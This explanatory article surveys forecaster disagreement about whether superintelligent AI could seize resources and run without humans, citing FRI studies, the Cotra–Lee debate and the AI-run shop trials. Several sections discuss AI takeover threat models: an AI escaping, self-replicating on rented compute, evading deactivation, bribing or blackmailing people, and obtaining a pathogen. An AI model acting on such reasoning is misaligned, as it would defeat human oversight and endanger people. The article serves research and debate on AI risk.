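# Could a superintelligent AI gain control of resources, and could it manage without human infrastructure? How forecasters disagree

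## What exactly do forecasters disagree about?

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that outdid the best chemists at chemistry, the best lawyers at law and the best generals at planning a campaign would probably qualify. A chess engine doesn't, because it can only play chess. Many forecasters expect AI of roughly this kind within the century, including some who aren't very worried about it. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people from two camps that disagreed sharply about the danger from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

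Forecasters disagree about whether an advanced AI, or the company or government that controls it, could gather enough money, computing power, industry and weapons to overpower everyone else. They also disagree about whether AI would keep needing power grids, chip factories and human labour, and for how long.

### The terms

Resource acquisition means gaining control of money, computing power, energy, materials, machines or people's labour, whether through theft or ordinary business. An AI that traded shares, rented servers with the profits and ran more copies of itself on those servers would be acquiring resources. So would an AI that bought electricity for a factory because the owner told it to.

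A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough that its holder could dominate all rivals combined. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the losing side with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

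The atomic bomb is a good test of the definition of a decisive advantage. When Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, put the idea to an online reading group, one participant proposed that the United States had held such an advantage just after the Second World War, since it could have bombed Soviet cities and then built more bombs while the Soviet Union was still recovering. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already lost a huge part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. The participants agreed that the bomb could destroy cities but disagreed about whether that would have been enough to win. Grace adds that copies of an AI could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different owners used them for different ends.

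Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" in January 2026. It refers to AI systems plus physical infrastructure that could keep running and growing if every human died. To keep running, the AI systems would need robots to maintain the power stations and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources.

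An AI could be clever enough to do all this and still not meet Cotra's definition. Suppose an AI could run a power station by operating robots, but people still did that job themselves. If the people then died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy the robots before the grid failed. Cotra thinks it is a strength of her definition that it depends on how AI is deployed. She expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own production as soon as AI can handle it, and she thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

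### Why an AI might seek resources, and whether it could get them

The usual argument that an AI would gather resources without anyone asking it to is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It has a reason to get more computing power, which would help it win, and money, which would pay for chess books and tutors. The goal itself gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues more generally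 that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even a modest goal may not prevent this. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if acquiring them had no downside for it.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions this in *Instrumental Divergence*, where he uses decision theory to work out what an agent with random desires would choose. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its current desires. He did not find that it would be more likely than not to acquire resources. One objection is that his models contain no action resembling resource acquisition. If that is right, they provide little evidence about it either way.

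Having a reason to do something is different from being able to do it. Nearly every company has a reason to want a monopoly, but very few get one. Bostrom himself acknowledges that agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily, or that compete with others of similar power, may often find further acquisition not worth the effort.

An AI's ability to take control can matter even if it has no motive to do so, since a government with an obedient AI could supply the motive, so it makes sense to consider ability separately. Holden Karnofsky does this in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes that AI systems are coordinating to overthrow humanity and asks whether they would win, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain every human. He thinks they could, even without superintelligence, because AI systems with roughly human skills might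 come to outnumber people and control more resources.

### Domination without independence, and independence without domination

The two disputes are easy to confuse because the most familiar scenario, in which an AI kills everyone and keeps operating, involves both. As Cotra points out, the AI would have to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, or it would destroy itself too.

A ruler can depend on the people it rules, as human rulers have always depended on farmers and builders. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces, and that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could cost-effectively do everything humans do. He doesn't expect people to put up with it. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems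 could take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while still needing humans for key physical tasks.

The idea that AI could become self-sufficient without dominating gets less attention but is just as coherent. This possibility only requires that the automated mines, factories and power stations belong to many owners, none of whom can overpower the rest.

| | AI still needs human workers | AI is self-sufficient |
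|---|---|---|
| One AI, or whoever controls it, dominates | An AI gives orders that nobody can successfully resist, while people still repair the power lines and staff the chip factories. | An AI controls a fully automated economy and would keep growing if humanity died out. |
| Nobody dominates | Rival companies and governments own the AI systems, and people build and maintain the machines, much as in 2026. | Robots run the whole supply chain for many rival owners, who remain strong enough to check one another. |

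Evidence about one dispute often does little to settle the other. If humanoid robots keep breaking down, that is a reason to expect AI to need people for longer (the dispute shown in the table's columns), but a much weaker reason to think that no AI could take control with people doing the manual work. In an argument contributed to Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that new technologies usually spread through the world, or at least through a country or coalition, before a small group can use them to dominate. That would still be a reason to doubt domination if every factory on Earth ran without people.

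The table also makes both questions look more like yes-or-no questions than they are. An AI could need tens of millions of workers, none, or any number in between. In her debate with Lee, Cotra says it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people or a thousand, because an AI might be able to coerce or recruit a thousand. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the physical work and nobody can tell how replaceable the remaining humans are.

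### Who the forecasters are

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's study grouped participants by how likely they thought an AI-caused existential catastrophe was (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation), and superforecasters made up nine of the eleven skeptics. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they preferred real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities to theory. The superforecasters' record deserves some weight, but nobody can yet score a forecast about AI in 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far accuracy about 2030 is a reason to trust someone's forecasts about the end of the century.

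AI risk researchers such as Cotra and Bostrom, who study how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, are generally more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, of which the chess robot is a small example. The concerned group in the study, unlike the skeptics, started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. All eleven members of the concerned group were domain experts, but the study is not a poll of AI experts against everyone else, because the eleven were referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, and two of the skeptics were also domain experts.

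Economists and growth modellers usually work from equations that relate output to labour, machines, materials and knowledge, which they can use to study how growth would change if machines took over the labour. The answer depends heavily on whether something else stays scarce, since a factory with unlimited robots and a fixed supply of copper will still run short of copper. Some economists also draw on the history of innovation. Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, said in remarks quoted by Grace that he never saw the choice between reasonable system architectures make a huge difference. If that still holds, it's harder for a single project to get far ahead of the others.

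Technology journalists and policy analysts tend to reason from products that already exist. Lee reported on Starship, whose sidewalk robots delivered lunches at George Mason University, and wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots were not everywhere, and he couldn't say exactly why. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra summarises Narayanan's more general claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. In his view, developers have to wait for their systems to fail under real conditions to learn from the failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

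### What a probability means for something that can happen only once

If a weather forecaster says "20% chance of rain" on a hundred different days, anyone can check the forecasts by counting how many of those days were wet. Forecasts of an AI takeover can't be checked this way because they concern a single event. Wikipedia's *Probability interpretations* explains that a single event has no probability under the frequentist interpretation, which treats probability as frequency of occurrence.

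AI forecasts make sense only on the subjective interpretation, in which a probability is a degree of belief. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* explains this with a coin that has landed but is still under someone's hand. Saying "50% heads" describes the speaker's ignorance and means they would accept a bet on heads at even odds. Likewise, someone who gives an event a 20% chance should be willing to risk one dollar to win four if it happens. Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, so in that case the odds only define what the number means. A long record of forecasts can show that a forecaster's 20% ratings were wrong, though a single outcome can't, because about a fifth of the events that a good forecaster rates at 20% should happen.

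The probability also depends on the deadline, and must be at least as high for "ever" as for "by 2100". In Cotra and Lee, Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI below 10% within 20 years (by 2046), at about 50% within 50 years (by 2076), and at 80 or 90% eventually. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, so she disagrees with Lee strongly about timing but much less about whether it will ever happen.

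The Forecasting Research Institute found that its two groups differed by about 20 percentage points on the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, but by 10 points on the probability of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. The second question also counted outcomes less severe than extinction or collapse, so the longer period can't account for all of the narrowing.

Forecasts depend on the exact outcome as much as on the date. Rosenberg and colleagues counted a collapse as unrecoverable only if, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the human population stayed below one million. AI rule over several billion living, working people would meet neither condition. A forecaster could therefore think that outcome quite likely and still give a very low probability of existential catastrophe.

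## How far apart are the forecasters, and how much of the gap is about physical power?

The Forecasting Research Institute first measured the gap in 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of disasters such as nuclear war and an AI catastrophe, and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups thought AI was several times more likely to cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, which the experts put at 12% and the superforecasters at 2.13%.

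Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters hadn't spent long enough with the case for worrying about AI, so the institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. For eight weeks, eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants argued on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, most of which had a moderator. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

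The forecasts barely changed. At the start, the concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% and the skeptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the two medians were 20% and 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", which lowers the catastrophe forecast but doesn't imply less belief that AI could gain control.

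This gap is so large partly because the institute invited skeptics who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament, and concerned participants whom it expected to say more than 10%. The collaboration's final medians differ by a factor of more than 160, whereas the tournament medians for extinction differ by a factor of eight. The tournament is therefore the better guide to how far apart superforecasters and AI experts were in general, while the collaboration is more useful for working out why they disagree.

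### When would AI become the main force in the world?

Skeptical and concerned forecasters nearly agree that powerful AI will arrive by 2100 (90% and 88%, respectively). Their agreement covers only cognitive performance, not whether AI could lay bricks or repair an electrical transformer.

The institute asked both groups in what year AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people held over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned forecasters and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never", which suggests they thought it less than 50% likely to happen at all.

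A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found these answers hard to interpret, and asked whether it would count if people deferred to AI advisers that really did represent their interests, or if humans gradually enhanced themselves until they were artificial intelligences. The question also doesn't specify whether one AI holds the power or thousands of rival ones do, so the answers aren't forecasts of a decisive strategic advantage. Still, ambiguity alone probably can't explain a difference of 405 years.

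The skeptics expected such a long delay mostly because of the physical world and the slow pace of adoption. They expected many important tasks to still need humans after AI had mastered 95% of cognitive work, just as rare situations have taken self-driving cars far longer to handle than ordinary driving. They also cited Moravec's paradox, that machines often find it easier to match adults at abstract reasoning than small children at seeing and moving. They thought an AI would need physical skills to accumulate power over physical resources. Ash, a skeptic (all participants in the study had aliases), argued in 2023 that if a substantially new technology was going to be widely available by 2030, it should already have a consumer market, and Ash saw none for robots that could do human-level tasks.

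The median skeptic also gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, perhaps because it cost too much or people had agreed to hold it back. The median concerned participant gave 4%. Concerned participants expected AI itself to shorten the delays. Teshi thought that human-level AI would soon lead to AI far beyond human experts, partly because it would speed up AI research in ways that hiring more people couldn't.

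The long tail seems to be a stronger argument that AI will go on needing people than that people will stay in charge. If AI directed 95% of the world's work and humans did the rest, AI could easily be the main force in the world already. The exception would be if AI couldn't go long without the remaining tasks and people were able to refuse to do them.

Many skeptics expected the danger to come later rather than not at all. For a set of severe outcomes ranging from extinction to a collapse in human well-being, the concerned group gave a 35% chance before 2100 and 3% for the century after. The skeptics gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century, and 20% for the years from 2200 to 3023.

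### Robots, logistics and remote towns

Ash doubted that AI could cause extinction without a huge advance in robotics, and attributed this partly to knowing how hard it is to keep machines running. Quentin, on the concerned side, replied that an AI might not need robots. People could act for it, either willingly or because it had bribed or blackmailed them, and it could do a lot through computer systems alone. This is a good argument that an AI could take control, since it would have billions of people to recruit from, but a weaker argument that it could cause extinction, since no people would then be left to act for it.

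Other skeptics saw killing everyone as a logistical problem that intelligence wouldn't make much easier. Gus thought that an all-out nuclear war with current stockpiles would very probably kill 60% of humanity but probably not 99.99%, and he expected much the same of an engineered virus. Claire pointed to Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people with no road or rail link to anywhere else. Ike pointed to Papua New Guinea, where about 75% of people live in rural areas at subsistence level. More than seven million people would be left if only that rural population survived.

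If seven million people survived, the study would not count this as an unrecoverable collapse unless their economy stayed tiny for a million years. Remote populations therefore matter much more to this study's forecasts than they would to a forecast of who controls the world's ports, data centres and armies, because very few of those are in remote places such as rural Papua New Guinea.

The concerned participants didn't think remoteness would protect anyone for long. Pascal expected that once an AI economy was growing at 15% a year, its growth would exceed 100% a year within one to ten years, and it would become capable of causing an existential catastrophe one to ten years after that. By then AI might have won enough public favour to reshape the world so that very few people lived out of reach. Vincent thought AI could cause such a catastrophe much earlier, while it was still worse than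 humans at moving around, by breaking into computers, copying itself and getting a laboratory to make a pathogen.

Pascal's route needs an industrial explosion, while Vincent's needs hardly any industry, so evidence against one doesn't weaken the other. Vincent's route also seems to leave the AI with nobody to run its power stations. Ume argued more generally that a superintelligence would find methods no human could think of. That may well be true, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it, because no fact about logistics could count against it.

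Even an AI that could reach and kill everyone might not do so. Blake, a skeptic, observed that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Xander, on the concerned side, replied that a superintelligence would be shortest of resources early on, before it expanded to other planets, and so would have little reason to leave Earth's resources to humans. Flint, another skeptic, wondered why the AI wouldn't settle for subjugating people or cooperating with them on unequal terms.

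Flint's alternative would be a complete victory for the AI, but the study wouldn't count it as an existential catastrophe. One anonymous skeptic wrote, "When we get to vastly superintelligent AI, of course it will take power," but expected things to go well because people would train the AI on human data and towards human goals. So the skeptics' 0.12% is a forecast about extinction and collapse, and some of those forecasters apparently thought AI would end up in control.

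### How much of the gap is physical?

The groups also disagreed about a disaster that could leave many people alive. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, while the skeptical group's was 1%. This 32-fold gap is considerably smaller than the gap for existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of reaching the last survivors explains part of the disagreement, but a large part remains.

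After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI had become a cheap and full substitute for human labour, or had changed the world just as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. A full substitute for human labour would presumably do physical work too, so these participants were assuming much of what the skeptics doubt about robots. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

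The 2023 study's forecasts can also be used to roughly separate ability from motive. For extinction by 2100 through human misuse of AI, where a person supplies the motive, the medians were 0.5% for the concerned group and 0.03% for the skeptics, a factor of about 17. For extinction caused intentionally by an AI, the medians were 12% and 0.02%, a factor of 600. Killing everyone should be about as hard physically whoever wants it done, so the two factors should be similar if the groups disagreed only about physical power. The second is about 36 times the first, most likely because the groups disagree about whether AI would want to kill people and would escape human control.

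By this calculation, physical power accounts for a factor of 17 at most, and that factor also includes disagreements about timing and about how well society would defend itself. The calculation is crude because it treats group medians as if they came from one person. The concerned participants may also have given a low figure for misuse because they didn't expect anyone to keep control of such an AI, in which case the disagreement about ability is larger than it looks. But the result is consistent with the other comparisons. Physical power seems to account for a substantial part of the gap, though probably less than half.

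### What evidence would change their minds?

The institute wanted cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. The researchers and participants proposed about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. They estimated the probability of a "yes" and what their forecast of existential catastrophe would be after a "yes". The researchers then calculated the forecast that a "no" would imply.

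The questions below relate most directly to resources and physical power. Each cell gives the concerned group's median, then the skeptics'. Because each figure is a separate median, the figures in a row aren't always consistent with each other.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe by 2100 if "yes" | Catastrophe by 2100 if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid deactivation (by 2030) | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.78% / 0.10% |
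| World output grows more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.50% | 19.75% / 0.10% |
| AI robot assembles a complex model car (by 2030) | 20% / 5% | 25% / 0.20% | 20% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters expect extinction-capable technology (in 2030) | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 25% / 0.19% |

The question that narrowed the gap between the groups the most was whether ARC Evals (now called METR), or a project with similar objectives, will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources", and successfully evade deactivation when operating "in the wild". A "yes" requires all three abilities.

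Blake and Yael's forecasts show how the answer could change the gap. Blake, a skeptic, put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.20%. Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 percentage points apart. Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance, and would move to 0.22% after a "yes" or 0.196% after a "no". Yael gave a "yes" a 31.5% chance, and would move to 30.5% or 19.4%. A "yes" would therefore widen the gap to about 30.3 points, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19.2.

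To weigh the two outcomes, the researchers combined the pair's probabilities of a "yes" into a single figure of 22.17%, using the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. On average, the best crux in the study would remove one point of disagreement out of nearly 23. (Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly larger reduction, 5.35% of the gap, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

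The median skeptic would become ten times as worried after a "yes" but gave it only a 1% chance, so most of the expected narrowing comes from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if 2030 passes without a "yes". Forecasters could also interpret a "yes" differently. James, a skeptic, pointed out that models might only barely have these abilities, and that the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their guardrails. Some concerned participants would find a "yes" reassuring because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time.

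The groups split more sharply over transformative growth of 15% a year, which would double world output in about five years. The lowest probability anyone in the concerned group gave it (15%) was above the highest any skeptic gave (11.2%). Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe by 2100 more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Pascal and Stella were both in the concerned group, but Pascal saw fast growth as a step towards catastrophe, while Stella thought it would mean that humanity had found a way to control very capable AI. A sustained boom would be strong evidence of what AI can do in the physical economy, but it might not narrow their disagreement.

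The robotics question hardly mattered to the skeptics, even though several of them had named robotics as a major obstacle. The question was whether, by January 2030, an AI with suitable hardware and written instructions could assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent. An appendix counts nine of the eleven skeptics as unmoved by the answer. That count may be wrong, because the same table conflicts with the main text about the concerned group's answers to this question, but the main results also show that the answer would have essentially no value to the median skeptic. Flint thought success was 75% likely and would have kept a forecast of 1.10% either way.

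The most likely explanation is that the question tested the wrong thing. Ash was worried about keeping machines running, and Flint thought AI would first need a major physical presence in people's lives. A single model car would be enough for a "yes", but it would be little evidence on either point. A question about how long robots in a chip factory could work without human repair would probably have been closer to what the skeptics doubted.

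The skeptics were more responsive to a question about lethal technology, which asks whether a panel of top superforecasters in 2030 will give more than a 90% chance that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100. Their median would be about four times as high after a "yes" as after a "no". The concerned group's median would be 25% in both cases, probably because most of the group already assumed that a superintelligence would find the means to cause extinction.

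The ten-minute answers, which include those on robotics and lethal technology, deserve less trust than the others. For one question, the researchers collected both ten-minute answers and answers that took about an hour. The question was how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37% in the ten-minute answers and 17% in the longer ones.

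### Slow history or a more capable species

Since no crux closed much of the gap, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for disagreements that went beyond AI. Teshi described one of them as a difference in defaults. Skeptics tend to list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned tend to do the same with the things that would have to go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, all five steps on a list will happen only about 3% of the time. The skeptics would then put the chance of extinction at about 3%, and the concerned would put it at about 97%.

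Multiplying the probabilities of the steps doesn't show which list of steps is right. The result is also misleading if the steps aren't independent, and here they probably aren't. An AI that had already acquired a great deal of money and computing power would find most later steps easier, which is a reason to distrust very low estimates that come from multiplying many probabilities. Similarly, a society that had controlled one dangerous AI might be better at controlling the next.

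Blake discussed this further on a call with Wesley, a concerned participant. Blake conceded that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time, but still put the risk at a fraction of a percent. Wesley couldn't see how those views were consistent. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for a vast number of outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be a fair description. Wesley then asked why humans should end up fine in nearly all of those outcomes.

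The skeptics' best argument is probably that people have often predicted a new technology would transform or destroy society, and the change has usually been slower and milder than they expected. The concerned group replies that none of those technologies was more capable than the people using it, and that a better comparison is what humans did to other large mammals. But one concerned participant lowered their forecast after looking more closely at how often other species had died out after humans arose. AI systems in 2026 also depend on people to keep them running, in a way that humans never depended on mammoths.

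Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. If the median superforecaster came to put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 5% or more, the skeptics' median for existential catastrophe would be 1%, compared with 0.02% otherwise. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, and the skeptics' median wouldn't change. Participants may have assumed that people whose reasoning they trusted would only change their minds in response to good evidence, so they weren't necessarily deferring to opinion alone.

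### How an early forecast turned out

At least one of the tournament's forecasts can already be checked. In 2022 the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal in 2035 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and the experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, five years before the experts expected and ten before the superforecasters did.

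This is some reason to think that superforecasters' timelines for AI are too long, but the evidence is about mathematics, not robots. By the spring of 2023 the skeptics were no longer consistently the more cautious group on intellectual tasks. They gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the concerned group gave 10%, and they were also slightly more optimistic about AI coding. On the model car, the skeptics gave 5% and the concerned group gave 20%. Someone whose forecast for olympiad problems was far too slow could still be right about robots. Each group also had only eleven people, who answered when GPT-4 was new, so their forecasts can't show what superforecasters or AI researchers in general would expect of robots in 2026.

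## How could an AI obtain money, computing power and human help?

In many stories about an AI takeover, the AI escapes from its developer and has to find its own money, computers and helpers. It could sell its work, rent computers or break into them, and persuade or pay people to do what it can't. The companies and governments that deploy an AI could also give it money, computers and help, in which case it would have no need to escape.

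Each kind of resource helps an AI get the others. With money, it could rent computers to run more copies of itself, and those copies could earn more money. The most useful crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's study was whether an AI could replicate and acquire resources, which depends partly on whether this loop works.

### Earning money

A skilled freelancer can work only a limited number of hours a week, but the owner of a skilled AI can run a thousand copies of it at once. The copies all have the same skills from the first hour and can work through the night. If each copy earns more than it costs to run, the surplus will pay for more copies.

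An AI's efforts to earn money could stall because banks check their customers' identities, online marketplaces close accounts that look fraudulent, and customers can hire another AI to do the same work. An AI that worked openly for a company would have little trouble with these checks, but it would face just as much competition.

AI systems that have run small businesses have had mixed results. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic put a version of its model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked the AI into selling them tungsten cubes far too cheaply. In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the AI better tools for tracking stock and customers, and made it research prices before quoting them. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.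 But people still stocked the shelves, and the AI had to check with a human before buying anything. An employee also had to stop it from agreeing to a contract that would have broken a 1958 US law on onion futures.

Anthropic's partner in the project, a start-up called Andon Labs, then tried larger businesses. It leased a shop in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders said that was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After four months Luna was down $62,000, Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports. Rent would account for almost half of that loss if it came out of the $100,000. Luna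 also approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in April 2026 with a budget of $21,000 and an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona set up the electricity, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), the café took in only $5,700 in its first few weeks and spent more than $16,000. The purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. An Andon Labs employee thought Mona kept forgetting earlier orders because the model can only take in a limited amount of text at a time.

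It's hard to know how much of this to blame on the AI, because none of the trials had a human-run shop for comparison, and plenty of new cafés lose money. Shops and cafés are also hard for an AI to run because so much of the work is physical. Someone who expects AI to make money by writing software or trading shares could reasonably say that these trials tested the wrong business. But Luna and Mona started with money, premises and a company to sign contracts for them, all of which an escaped AI would have to get for itself.

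### When would a population of copies grow?

In November, the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many days, Mona's token costs (the charge for the text that the model reads and writes) matched or exceeded revenue, leaving nothing for coffee or wages. An AI can pay for more copies of itself from its earnings only if each copy earns more per hour than it spends on computing power.

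Current rental prices give a rough idea of what an AI would have to earn. From 1 October 2026, the cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for an H100, an older Nvidia chip for running AI models, and $8.50 for a newer B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Suppose each copy of the AI needs one H100 and earns $6 an hour around the clock. After rent, it keeps $1.50 an hour, or $1,080 over a 30-day month. Renting an H100 for a month costs $3,240, so after a month 100 copies could pay the next month's rent for 33 more copies.

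More generally, let *w* be what a copy earns per hour and *c* what its computing costs per hour. If the only cost of adding a copy is a month's rent in advance, the population's monthly growth rate is

$$g = \frac{w - c}{c}$$

In the example this is a third, which means the population doubles in about ten weeks.

The result depends heavily on rent. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, put the market price of an H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 in August. At $2, the same copy would keep $4 an hour, and the population would triple every month. Of two later reports on how much the H100's rent has risen since January, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%. A growing population of copies would also add to the demand for chips, and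 if it became large enough, it would push up its own rent.

Assuming one chip per copy is a simplification. The largest models need several chips, but a server can run many copies at once. Eight B200s cost $68 an hour at Nebius's prices, so each copy would cost $3.40 an hour if the server ran 20 copies and $68 if it ran only one. An AI hiding on a single server would struggle to cover its costs if it had little work, even if a busy company could make a good profit with the same model.

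A copy's earnings also depend on how many others offer the same work. Suppose the first 100 copies earn $6 an hour each because customers spend a total of $600 an hour on that kind of work. If total spending stays fixed, 133 copies will earn $4.51 each, barely more than the rent, so growth will stop after the first month. If lower prices attract more customers, growth can last longer. The right-hand column of the table assumes customers buy four times as much work when the price halves.

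| Copies offering the work | Hourly earnings per copy, fixed spending | Hourly earnings per copy, growing demand |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 133 | $4.51 | $5.20 |
| 178 | $3.37 | $4.50 |
| 200 | $3.00 | $4.24 |

In both columns, growth stops once earnings fall to the $4.50 rent. Added copies lower earnings no matter who owns them, so another company's AI could meet the demand before the first AI had grown at all. A rival that rented its H100s for $3 an hour could charge $4 and make a profit, while copies paying $4.50 would lose money at that price.

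Competition is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an AI could grow quickly through its earnings if customers could easily hire others just as good, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence could. If a superintelligence could design a drug that no other AI or human could, it would have no close competitors and could charge far more than its computing cost. It could also switch to other work whenever one market filled up.

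### Obtaining computing power

An AI with money could rent computing power from cloud companies over the internet, so it wouldn't need to own any chips. Because an AI is software, it can run on any suitable computer that has a copy of it. If one company shut it down, copies elsewhere could keep running.

But cloud companies check their customers' identities, and much of the most powerful hardware sits in large data centres whose owners can cut off a customer. An escaped AI could spread itself across many small computers, but a large model runs badly on chips without fast connections between them. Governments and chip makers could also control new chips more tightly once they knew AI systems were trying to obtain them. So an AI that kept running somewhere might still never get more than a small share of the world's computing power.

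The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested some of the skills an escaped AI would need. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 tests, which include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked results on 11 of the tests, which cover some of the barriers that people expect to hold an AI back. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

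The models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and to keep their access afterwards. The institute warns that its tests simplify the real tasks, and it judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If an AI had a 60% chance of success at each of four steps, and success at one didn't affect the others, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each failed attempt might alert someone.

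The institute found no evidence that any model had tried to replicate without prompting. The newest models in its report came out in October 2025, so the results probably understate what the best systems could do a year later.

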